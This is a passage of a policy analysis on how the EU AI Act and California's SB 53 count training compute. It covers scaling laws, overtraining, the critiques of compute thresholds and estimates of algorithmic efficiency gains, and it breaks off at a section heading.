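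The guidelines' exception for public data is harder to defend if the compute total is meant to indicate capability. The Commission's practical reason for it is that a developer collecting text from the internet may be unable to tell which text a model wrote. But as the guidelines are worded, a developer could generate a dataset, publish it, and then leave the compute used to generate it out of its own total, even though publishing the data doesn't change what the model learns from it.

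The Commission's rule requires a developer that buys private synthetic data to count the forward passes that produced it. If another company's closed model generated the data, the buyer probably doesn't know how many parameters were active or how many samples the seller discarded, so it can only estimate the compute and record its assumptions.

California's SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. A regulator could argue that generating it is part of the "computing for the original training run", and a developer could reply that it is preparation for that run. Two companies that trained in the same way could therefore report different totals without either clearly breaking the law.

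### Experiments, merged models and low precision

Before a large run, developers train smaller models to compare designs. The Commission doesn't count the compute for this work if it improves the final model only through what the researchers learn. Erben and colleagues agree, and treat abandoned branches of development as general research. DeepSeek also leaves its earlier research and experiments out of its published chip-hours.

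It is less clear how to count the compute of an interrupted run. If training becomes unstable, a developer may resume from an earlier saved version of the model. The discarded steps did not affect the final parameters, so the Commission's general rule seems to exclude them, but its annex does not address the case. A count based on chip-hours will include those steps unless the developer subtracts them. This question does not arise for DeepSeek-V3 because DeepSeek never had to roll back its training.

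Training compute is harder to count when a developer merges models, either by averaging the parameters of several trained models or by using existing models as the starting experts of a new mixture-of-experts model. The Commission requires the developer to include the compute used to produce the weights it combines. If a company builds a model from four separately trained models that each took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the European threshold before any further training. When models serve as starting points in this way, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, which gives 4 × 10^24 FLOP here. They argue that the new model mainly reuses abilities its components already have, but admit that a developer could hide compute under their rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. SB 53 refers to modifications of "a preceding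 foundation model" and gives no method for counting compute when several are combined.

Lower-precision arithmetic represents each number with fewer bits, so a chip can do more operations in the same time. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation because models trained with the same number of operations at 32-bit and 16-bit precision perform almost equally well. SB 53 counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, so its count could leave out much of a model's training compute if developers began to train largely with integers.

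More radical designs make the count less meaningful. BitNet, an experimental type of language model, replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the 6 in 6ND to as little as 0.16, but they derive that number from energy use. If additions still count as operations, removing all the multiplications would only halve the total. A regulator would have to decide whether to count arithmetic operations or something closer to the energy they use.

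### When a developer must notify

The AI Act's two-week notification period can begin before training does, because the Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run. A provider whose estimate is above the threshold should then notify the Commission, giving the compute to two significant figures and explaining how it made the estimate.

A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring the model's training compute. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the threshold a year later through further training. This seems to be in tension with Recital 111, which refers to work done before deployment, though a provider can fairly describe each updated version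 as a new deployment.

Erben and colleagues considered when a provider counts as knowing that it will cross the threshold. Three to twelve months before training, it may know how many chips it will have but not how it will use them. They favour the point when the provider commits chips to a settled design, usually between a few days and two weeks before training starts. The compute estimate is reliable by then, but the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested, so they suggest further reports once training is complete and once the model is final. A provider that contests its model's status at the first notification has to rely on forecasts of the model's capabilities, and the systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

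SB 53 requires no equivalent notification. The first document a developer must publish about a frontier model may be the transparency report due at release, which doesn't have to state the model's training compute.

### Checking the declared total

Regulators depend heavily on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators have no independent technical way to confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. EU law requires providers to document their computational resources and energy consumption and give this information to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement through fines. A draft regulation described in LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* sets out how the Commission could get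 access to a model's weights, source code and infrastructure. The weights would confirm the number of parameters but not how many tokens the developer trained on, so the Commission would still need training records.

Erben and colleagues propose comparing a provider's 6ND estimate with its chip-time estimate, and both with the energy used in training. They would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence that something is wrong. This test would catch a gross understatement but would miss a developer that reported 8 × 10^24 instead of 1.2 × 10^25. The comparison between the two estimates is also weaker if the provider calculates utilisation in the usual way, from the tokens its chips process per second. The chip-time formula then contains the same parameter and token counts as 6ND, so the two estimates will agree even if those counts are false. A regulator would need utilisation figures from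 another source.

Cloud companies' rental records could provide some of that evidence, since they put an upper limit on the compute used in a run. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers own their chips or belong to the same company as their cloud provider. Spreading a run over several sites doesn't change its legal compute total, only how easily a regulator can detect the run.

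Erben and colleagues suggest finding undeclared training runs by requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, keeping a register of large computing clusters and protecting employees who report violations. They also suggest that if a model performs much better on tests than its declared compute would predict, the regulator could investigate whether the developer had understated the total. A developer with unusually efficient methods would produce the same pattern, so the regulator would need the training records to distinguish efficiency from underreporting.

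## How scaling laws connect compute to capability

To judge whether a model performs better than its declared compute would predict, a regulator needs to know how well models trained with that much compute normally perform. Scaling laws give the best available estimate. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, record each model's error, and fit a formula to the results. They can then use the formula to predict a larger model's error before training it. Predicting the model's capabilities from that error is less reliable.

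Researchers call this error the loss. To measure it, they give a trained model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each correct next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so lower is better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.69; at 15%, the loss would be 1.90. Some sources instead use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.90 is a perplexity of about 6.7.

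### Size, data and the Chinchilla formula

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from just 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or compute. Each tenfold increase in efficiently allocated compute cut loss by about 11%. For a given number of parameters, a deep, narrow network did about as well as a shallow, wide one. Without these regularities, there would be little reason to expect a single count of operations to describe a training run.

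Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Developers followed this approach for two years, and GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter. In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the parameter adjustments shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

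Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Even at one company, with equal compute and nearly the same data and methods, capability depended on how the developer divided the compute between model size and training data.

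The formula they fitted is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for training it on finite data. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

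Hoffmann and colleagues' published values for these constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed, and rounding had made the fit worse. The published constants implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, although Chinchilla itself had 20 and the team's two other methods also pointed to about 20. The corrected fit agrees with them:

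L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

A model is compute-optimal when its split between size (N) and data (D) gives the lowest loss for its training compute. If compute is fixed, a developer that raises N by 1% must cut D by about 1%. Under the corrected formula, this shrinks the size penalty by about 0.35% and increases the data penalty by about 0.37%. The change lowers the loss only while the size penalty is larger, so the best split is where the two penalties are about equal. Because the exponents are nearly the same, the penalties stay about equal as N and D grow together.

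Work since 2025 has mostly supported the 20-to-1 ratio but has raised doubts about the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice holds up when the inputs to the fit are deliberately altered. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' other methods, which fits a parabola to models trained with equal compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the two-variable formula has no theoretical basis and generally fits the data worse than standard machine-learning methods do. It recommends using a neural network for the fit instead.

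*Skaling* (2026) keeps an explicit formula but couples model size and data in the way Kaplan and colleagues did. On one large collection of training runs, its error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. But the two formulas had almost the same error on the most distant predictions in that test, which are the most relevant to thresholds because thresholds lie far beyond the experiments. Quite different fits can also describe the same runs about equally well, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses.

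### The thresholds on the curve

At 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N, so the training compute 6ND becomes 120N². A budget of 10^25 FLOP therefore pays for the square root of 10^25/120 parameters, or about 290 billion, and 20 times as many tokens. In the corrected formula, the size penalty is then 0.050 and the data penalty 0.045, which gives a loss of 1.912. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

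| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 2.032 | |
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.960 | 0.072 |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 1.880 | 0.032 |

These figures are extrapolations. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the recovered Chinchilla data stop at 16.2 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens. The model in the 10^25 row exceeds both limits by a factor of about 18, and the one in the 10^26 row by a factor of more than 55. Hoffmann and colleagues warned of "significant uncertainty" in extrapolating so far. They also saw a slight bend in the data at high compute, which suggested that their formula might overestimate the best model size.

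The predicted losses also depend on the choice of fit. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally obtained, before rounding, give losses of 1.84 and 1.80 at the two thresholds. Both fits describe the same experiments, but they differ by 0.07 at 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the predicted gap between the European and Californian thresholds. Current models also use different data, tokens and training methods, so their losses would not match the table even if the formula were exact.

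The shape of the curve is more reliable than the exact loss values it predicts, and it has no step at either threshold. Compute-optimal models trained with 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP differ in predicted loss by less than 0.0004, but the AI Act presumes that only the second has high-impact capabilities. The curve is just as smooth at 3 × 10^25 or 7 × 10^25. Legislators have to set a threshold somewhere, and a round number is easy to remember, but scaling laws give no reason to choose it.

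The fit treats 1.817 of the loss as the unpredictability of the text, which no amount of training removes. At 10^25 FLOP the loss is 1.912, so training can lower it by at most another 0.095. Ten times more compute lowers it to 1.880, which removes a third of that remainder. Every other factor of ten in the table also removes a third of what is left, so the improvements shrink in absolute terms.

A small fall in average loss can also come from a large change on a few tokens. Most tokens are either easy, such as the second half of a common phrase, or impossible to guess, such as a stranger's name. A few depend on whether the model has followed an argument or worked out a sum. If the whole fall of 0.032 came from one token in every hundred, the probability of the right answer at that token would rise about 24-fold, for example from 4% to 97%. Real improvements are spread over more tokens, but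 the average loss alone doesn't show how they are distributed.

Users can notice a difference in loss as small as the second decimal place, as a comparison of Chinchilla and Gopher shows. The corrected formula predicts losses of 1.974 for Chinchilla and 2.000 for Gopher. That difference of 0.026 is smaller than the gap in predicted loss between the two legal thresholds, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU and almost 11 points higher on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks. Further along the curve, the same difference in loss won't necessarily produce the same difference in test scores.

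### Overtraining

The 20-to-1 ratio of training tokens to parameters minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that it is optimal only in that sense. Meta exceeded the ratio with its smaller Llama models, because extra data can make up for a smaller size and a smaller model is cheaper to run. This practice, called overtraining, usually saves money when the product is popular.

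Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, nearly twice the compute-optimal ratio. If Meta's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on the same 15.6 trillion tokens, its ratio was more than 220. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) summarises research that includes the expected cost of inference when calculating the best model size, which then depends on how much a developer expects people to use the model.

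Three hypothetical models show how this affects a compute threshold. The losses come from the corrected formula, and the last column uses the rule that generating a token takes about 2N operations.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | FLOP per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrained | 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | 1.925 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
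| Compute-optimal, same loss | 198 billion | 4 trillion | 4.7 × 10^24 | 1.925 | 4.0 × 10^11 |
| Compute-optimal, lower loss | 250 billion | 5 trillion | 7.5 × 10^24 | 1.917 | 5.0 × 10^11 |

The overtrained model is the only one above the European threshold, but it does not have the lowest predicted loss. Its developer used more than twice the training compute of the 198-billion-parameter model to reach the same loss, which brought the overtrained model into a stricter legal tier. In return, it needs only about a third as many operations to generate each token, so the developer recovers the extra training compute after about 21 trillion generated tokens.

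These numbers are rougher than the ones for compute-optimal models because the recovered Chinchilla data come mostly from models near the best ratio of tokens to parameters, while the overtrained model in the example has more than 340 tokens per parameter. The formula also assumes that every token is new. A developer that ran out of good text and repeated it would use just as much compute per token but gain less from the additional training.

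Even so, overtraining shows that a compute threshold can rank models wrongly without any change in algorithms or any attempt to avoid the law. In this example, the error equals about a factor of two in compute. Overtrained models usually use more training compute than their capability suggests, so an ordinary threshold will cover some small models that are cheap to run and miss a somewhat better one whose developer cared less about running costs.

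### From loss to skills

Loss matters here, although no statute regulates it directly, because a model that predicts text better should also be better at the things people write about, such as chemistry or computer code. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes this case strongly in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He regards most other techniques in AI as ways to use the intelligence that pre-training produces, and proposes loss as a common measure of progress for developers.

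A test on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, partly supports this view. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) examined 19 such models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The post compared each model's loss after pre-training, which measures its error in predicting text, with the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the scores.

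However, release date accounted for much of this pattern. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open-weight models were improving. Better text prediction cannot explain that part of the improvement, which probably came mainly from advances in post-training. The sample was small, at nineteen models, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Figures from OpenAI suggest that for a while it held even more strongly for those models.

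OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on unseen code from its own software. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the later reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had one of 149.

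Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which pre-training loss does not measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) accepts that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training but lists this gap among its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The AI Act and SB 53 do count the compute a developer uses for reinforcement learning, but legislators cannot use the Chinchilla formula to estimate how much capability that compute adds.

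Loss figures from different sources are also hard to compare. The German news site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99, roughly half what the Chinchilla formula predicts for a far larger training run. This does not mean GPT-3.5 was the better model, because OpenAI measured its loss on computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose, and divided the text into tokens differently. A regulator that wanted to replace a FLOP threshold with a loss threshold would have to require everyone to use the same test text and measurement method.

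A model with lower loss can still give fewer correct answers on the same text, because loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. A model that assigns 90% probability to the right token has a lower loss on it than one that assigns 51%, though both would choose correctly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that choosing the model with the lowest perplexity will therefore sometimes mean choosing the less accurate one. This is a larger concern when the models are close.

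A single benchmark can also make steady progress in capability look like a sudden jump. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks and 200 models into a single scale of capability, and assumes that a model's score on any one benchmark follows an S-shaped curve. While the model is much too weak for the questions, its score stays near zero or the level of guessing, even as the model improves. The score then climbs quickly and flattens again near 100%.

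Researchers still dispute how many of the sudden jumps in capability are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected tasks on which models scored at about chance until training compute reached a certain point, and then improved sharply. Critics replied that strict scoring creates many of these jumps, because it can make gradual improvement in the underlying skill look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time solves 11% of the problems. At 90% it solves 35%, and at 98% it solves 82%.

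This explanation is convincing for some tasks, but it offers a regulator limited reassurance because strict marking is often realistic. A computer exploit with one wrong instruction usually fails, so the ability to write a working one may appear over a narrow range of compute even if the model itself improves smoothly. The smooth underlying curve helps predict when that will happen only if someone measures it in advance and knows what level is enough. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale.

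A model's performance on individual skills tracks its average performance only loosely. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and tied on two, but did worse on college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. A regulator concerned with one danger, such as help with a biological weapon, would want to know about a single skill rather than the average. A developer can also improve a model on one subject without adding compute, by shifting the training data towards that subject.

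The constants in the Chinchilla formula describe general text, so a model trained on protein or DNA sequences would need constants of its own. Its loss also can't be compared with a chatbot's, because the two models predict different things. Executive Order 14110 set a separate, lower threshold for biological models, but the statutes now in force have no separate threshold for these models in their strictest duties.

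### Hooker's critique

The best-known critique of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the language-model developer Cohere, argues that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She bases this partly on the trend in models and partly on the limits of prediction.

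Hooker points to a trend of small models beating much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of large models scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Hooker attributes this to cleaner data and better training techniques, which make up for smaller size.

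These comparisons count parameters, while the statutes count operations, and an overtrained small model can use more compute than a larger one. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. To match the training compute of a model 22 times its size, a small model needs 22 times as many tokens, which is a large but not unprecedented increase. Some of Hooker's examples may therefore show developers using compute to train on more data instead of to train larger models. The leaderboard doesn't distinguish this from true gains in efficiency, so it is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it first appears, though it is good evidence against parameter thresholds.

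Hooker's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that legislators can't set a threshold in the right place without knowing which abilities appear at which amount of compute, and researchers have a poor record of predicting this. None of the policies Hooker examined justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version of the case for policymakers, contrasts compute thresholds with the medical threshold for low birth weight, which doctors use because good evidence links weight directly to the risk of harm. No comparable evidence links a count of operations to the risk from an AI model, and the smooth curve above supports Hooker on this point.

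In 2024, Hooker objected that no deployed model met the American threshold, so it addressed imagined future risks and ignored existing ones. The claim about deployed models no longer holds, since by November 2026 David Sacks was putting leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. The point about present harms still stands, because some of them have little to do with scale. Hooker cites research in which larger models produced more toxic text, well below any legal threshold. Hoffmann and colleagues found almost no difference in toxicity between Chinchilla and Gopher across 25,000 samples from each.

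Defenders of thresholds concede much of this but still support using them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, accepts that small models sometimes beat large ones. But it argues that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in them first. A threshold used as a first filter only has to find those models, and testing every model instead would burden start-ups. The article proposes setting the threshold just above the current generation of models and raising it if the next generation proves harmless.

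*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that stricter rules should rest on better proxies. A government should weigh costs and benefits carefully before it restricts how a company may release a model, and a FLOP count is poor evidence for that. If the rule only requires registration, a bad proxy means that some companies do more paperwork than intended.

The reply rebuts the claim that an imperfect proxy is useless, but how much error a filter can tolerate depends on where the threshold is. Compute is a very good guide to which model is more capable when the models' training compute differs by a factor of a thousand, as it does between GPT-3 and the leading models of 2026. It is a poor guide within a factor of two or three, where overtraining alone can reverse the order. Errors of that size do no harm if legislators set the threshold at a tenth of the least compute that could produce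 a dangerous model, but there is no margin for them if legislators set it where the frontier happens to be, as Transformer suggests.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute a capability needs today would lose that margin in about 15 months.

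## Better algorithms and data: the same capability from less compute

That sixfold rate is one of several estimates, which range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take only 10^25 after five years at the slowest rate, or after less than seven months at the fastest. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers measure different things, not all of which matter to a compute threshold.

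Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers express an improvement as a multiplier on compute. If a new method matches an old one with a third of the operations, a developer that adopts it has, in effect, three times the budget:

effective compute = efficiency × training compute

Better training data is also an efficiency gain, because it lets a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. AI laws count only the training compute.

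A tenfold gain in efficiency moves the whole Chinchilla curve one order of magnitude to the left, but the legal thresholds don't move with it. A developer can then use 10^25 FLOP to reach the loss that used to take 10^26, or use 10^26 FLOP to reach the loss that used to take 10^27.

### How fast efficiency improves

The usual starting point is a threefold gain each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each training token counts for more every year:

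L = A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The formula has no constant E, because it could not be estimated reliably from the data. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year that people usually round to three. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the published version, Ho and colleagues gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a fall of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

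Developers added compute and improved their methods in the same years, so it is hard to separate the two effects statistically. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, returned to this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He describes Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower, and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

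Ho and colleagues reached their sixfold estimate in 2025 by a different method, using their benchmark-based capability scale. They first estimated how much capability rises with compute by comparing models within each of three Llama families, whose members share a training recipe. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. Leading models improved by 0.297 points a year more than expected from their compute. Achieving that extra gain through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute. The result depends heavily on the 0.168 figure. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, using the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

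*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) gives the fastest estimate. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The lines range from about 9-fold to 30,000-fold a year, even excluding those based on only two models, and developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks. Yet one critic who called the method unreliable expected the compute needed to match a leading open-weight model to fall about 13-fold in a year.

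Scher calls this quantity catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once one developer has reached it. It includes gains from post-training and from learning from a stronger model's outputs, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. Catch-up progress is the quantity that matters for a threshold, because a capable model falls below the threshold whether its developer invented a better algorithm or learned from a rival's model.

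*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives the newest estimate and the slowest rate, based on an experiment rather than an analysis of existing models. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, combined them in small training runs, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2025 recipe and text together needed about a fifteenth of the compute of the 2019 pair to reach the same score, a gain of 1.57-fold a year (interval 1.49 to 1.65). The interval is narrow because the experiment controlled factors that other studies had to infer, but its largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold. It also left out post-training, synthetic data and whatever companies keep secret. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a similar gain of 1.6-fold a year with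 data and model size held fixed.

| Yearly fall in compute | Source | Time for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small pre-training experiments | 5.1 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024, pre-training only | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025, benchmark scale | 15 months |
| 10-fold | Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, all training | 12 months |
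| 20-fold | Scher's overall guess, catch-up | 9 months |

With a threefold reduction in required compute each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes less than 10^25 after about 2.1 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the same rate with a training run that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 2024 estimate alongside a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the threefold rate in *The Price of Progress* (2025). The threefold rate offers limited support for the 2024 estimate because it comes from the falling price of running open models, not from the compute used to train them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also cautions that this rate is based on two benchmarks and a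 few open models over a short period.

The experimental rate is probably too slow to use for a compute threshold, because it omits most of what companies have done since 2023. Scher's rate is probably too fast, because a benchmark score can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. A legislator would do better to assume that the compute needed for a given capability will fall tenfold within one to two years rather than within five.

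### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some of the largest efficiency gains depend on how much compute the developer uses, so they are not the single multiplier assumed so far for every training run. To find the source of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies over roughly a decade, they removed modern improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested were worth less than 10-fold, and adding published estimates for those they could not test brought the total to less than 100-fold.

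Much of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, which replaced an older network design, the LSTM, after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows with the compute budget.

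Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the paper uses as the 2023 scale, gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer. The Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters contributes another 3.7-fold gain, and everything else contributes 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The extrapolation is large. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 scale.

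If the finding holds, a single old invention can look like continuing algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that when developers adopt a design whose advantage grows with compute, and then keep adding compute, its measured lead over the old design widens every year, even if nobody discovers anything else. The measured rate of progress also depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the efficiency of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant twofold relative to ordinary transformers.

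The sensible baseline for measuring efficiency gains against a legal threshold is the set of methods developers were using when the threshold was set. By October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure, developers had already adopted the transformer and the Chinchilla ratio. Those two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, measured in orders of magnitude. The long-run rate is therefore poor evidence of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability will fall below today's thresholds, and models released since 2023 are better evidence.

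The finding also suggests that small developers have gained less from new algorithms than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have improved compute efficiency only 20-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scales, but suggests that developers may have found algorithms of this kind because they were scaling up. If so, developers limited to less compute might look for methods that suit smaller scales, and past gains would understate what they could find.

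### Where the gains come from

Better data seems to be the largest recent source of compute savings, at least for small models. Patel and Han found that changing only the training text gave a 12.0-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7-fold from changing only the model recipe. The 2019 text is about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 text comes from a scrape of the whole web, which its makers filtered with a program trained to predict which pages will improve a model.

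The combined gain was 15-fold, below the two gains' product of about 44. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own tests, where the individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains reported for separate improvements therefore overstates what a developer gets by adopting them all.

The benefit of better data at the scale of the thresholds is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at no more than about threefold, because most of the older web datasets in one large comparison were within about that factor of one another. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run would have to repeat it many times. But developers can create new data as well as filter old data. Millidge (2025) argues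 in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data explains most of the gains. In describing this argument, Epoch AI emphasizes the move from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks developers want models to do well.

Mixture-of-experts designs roughly halve the compute needed to reach a given capability, according to the published estimates that Gundlach and colleagues use. This directly lowers the operation count used for legal thresholds, because inactive parameters perform no operations.

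Optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters, have given smaller gains. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, switching from the simplest common optimiser to Adam, the standard for years, saved less than half the compute. Millidge reports that a newer optimiser, Muon, is starting to replace a version of Adam. Changes to how the network rescales its internal signals or represents word order also each saved less than half the compute.

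Patel and Han argue that such changes mainly help by keeping training stable, which makes very large runs possible. Some of these changes don't reduce the operation count. FlashAttention, for example, runs the attention calculation faster on a chip and uses less energy, but the number of operations stays the same, so the model's position relative to a threshold doesn't change.

### Models released since 2023

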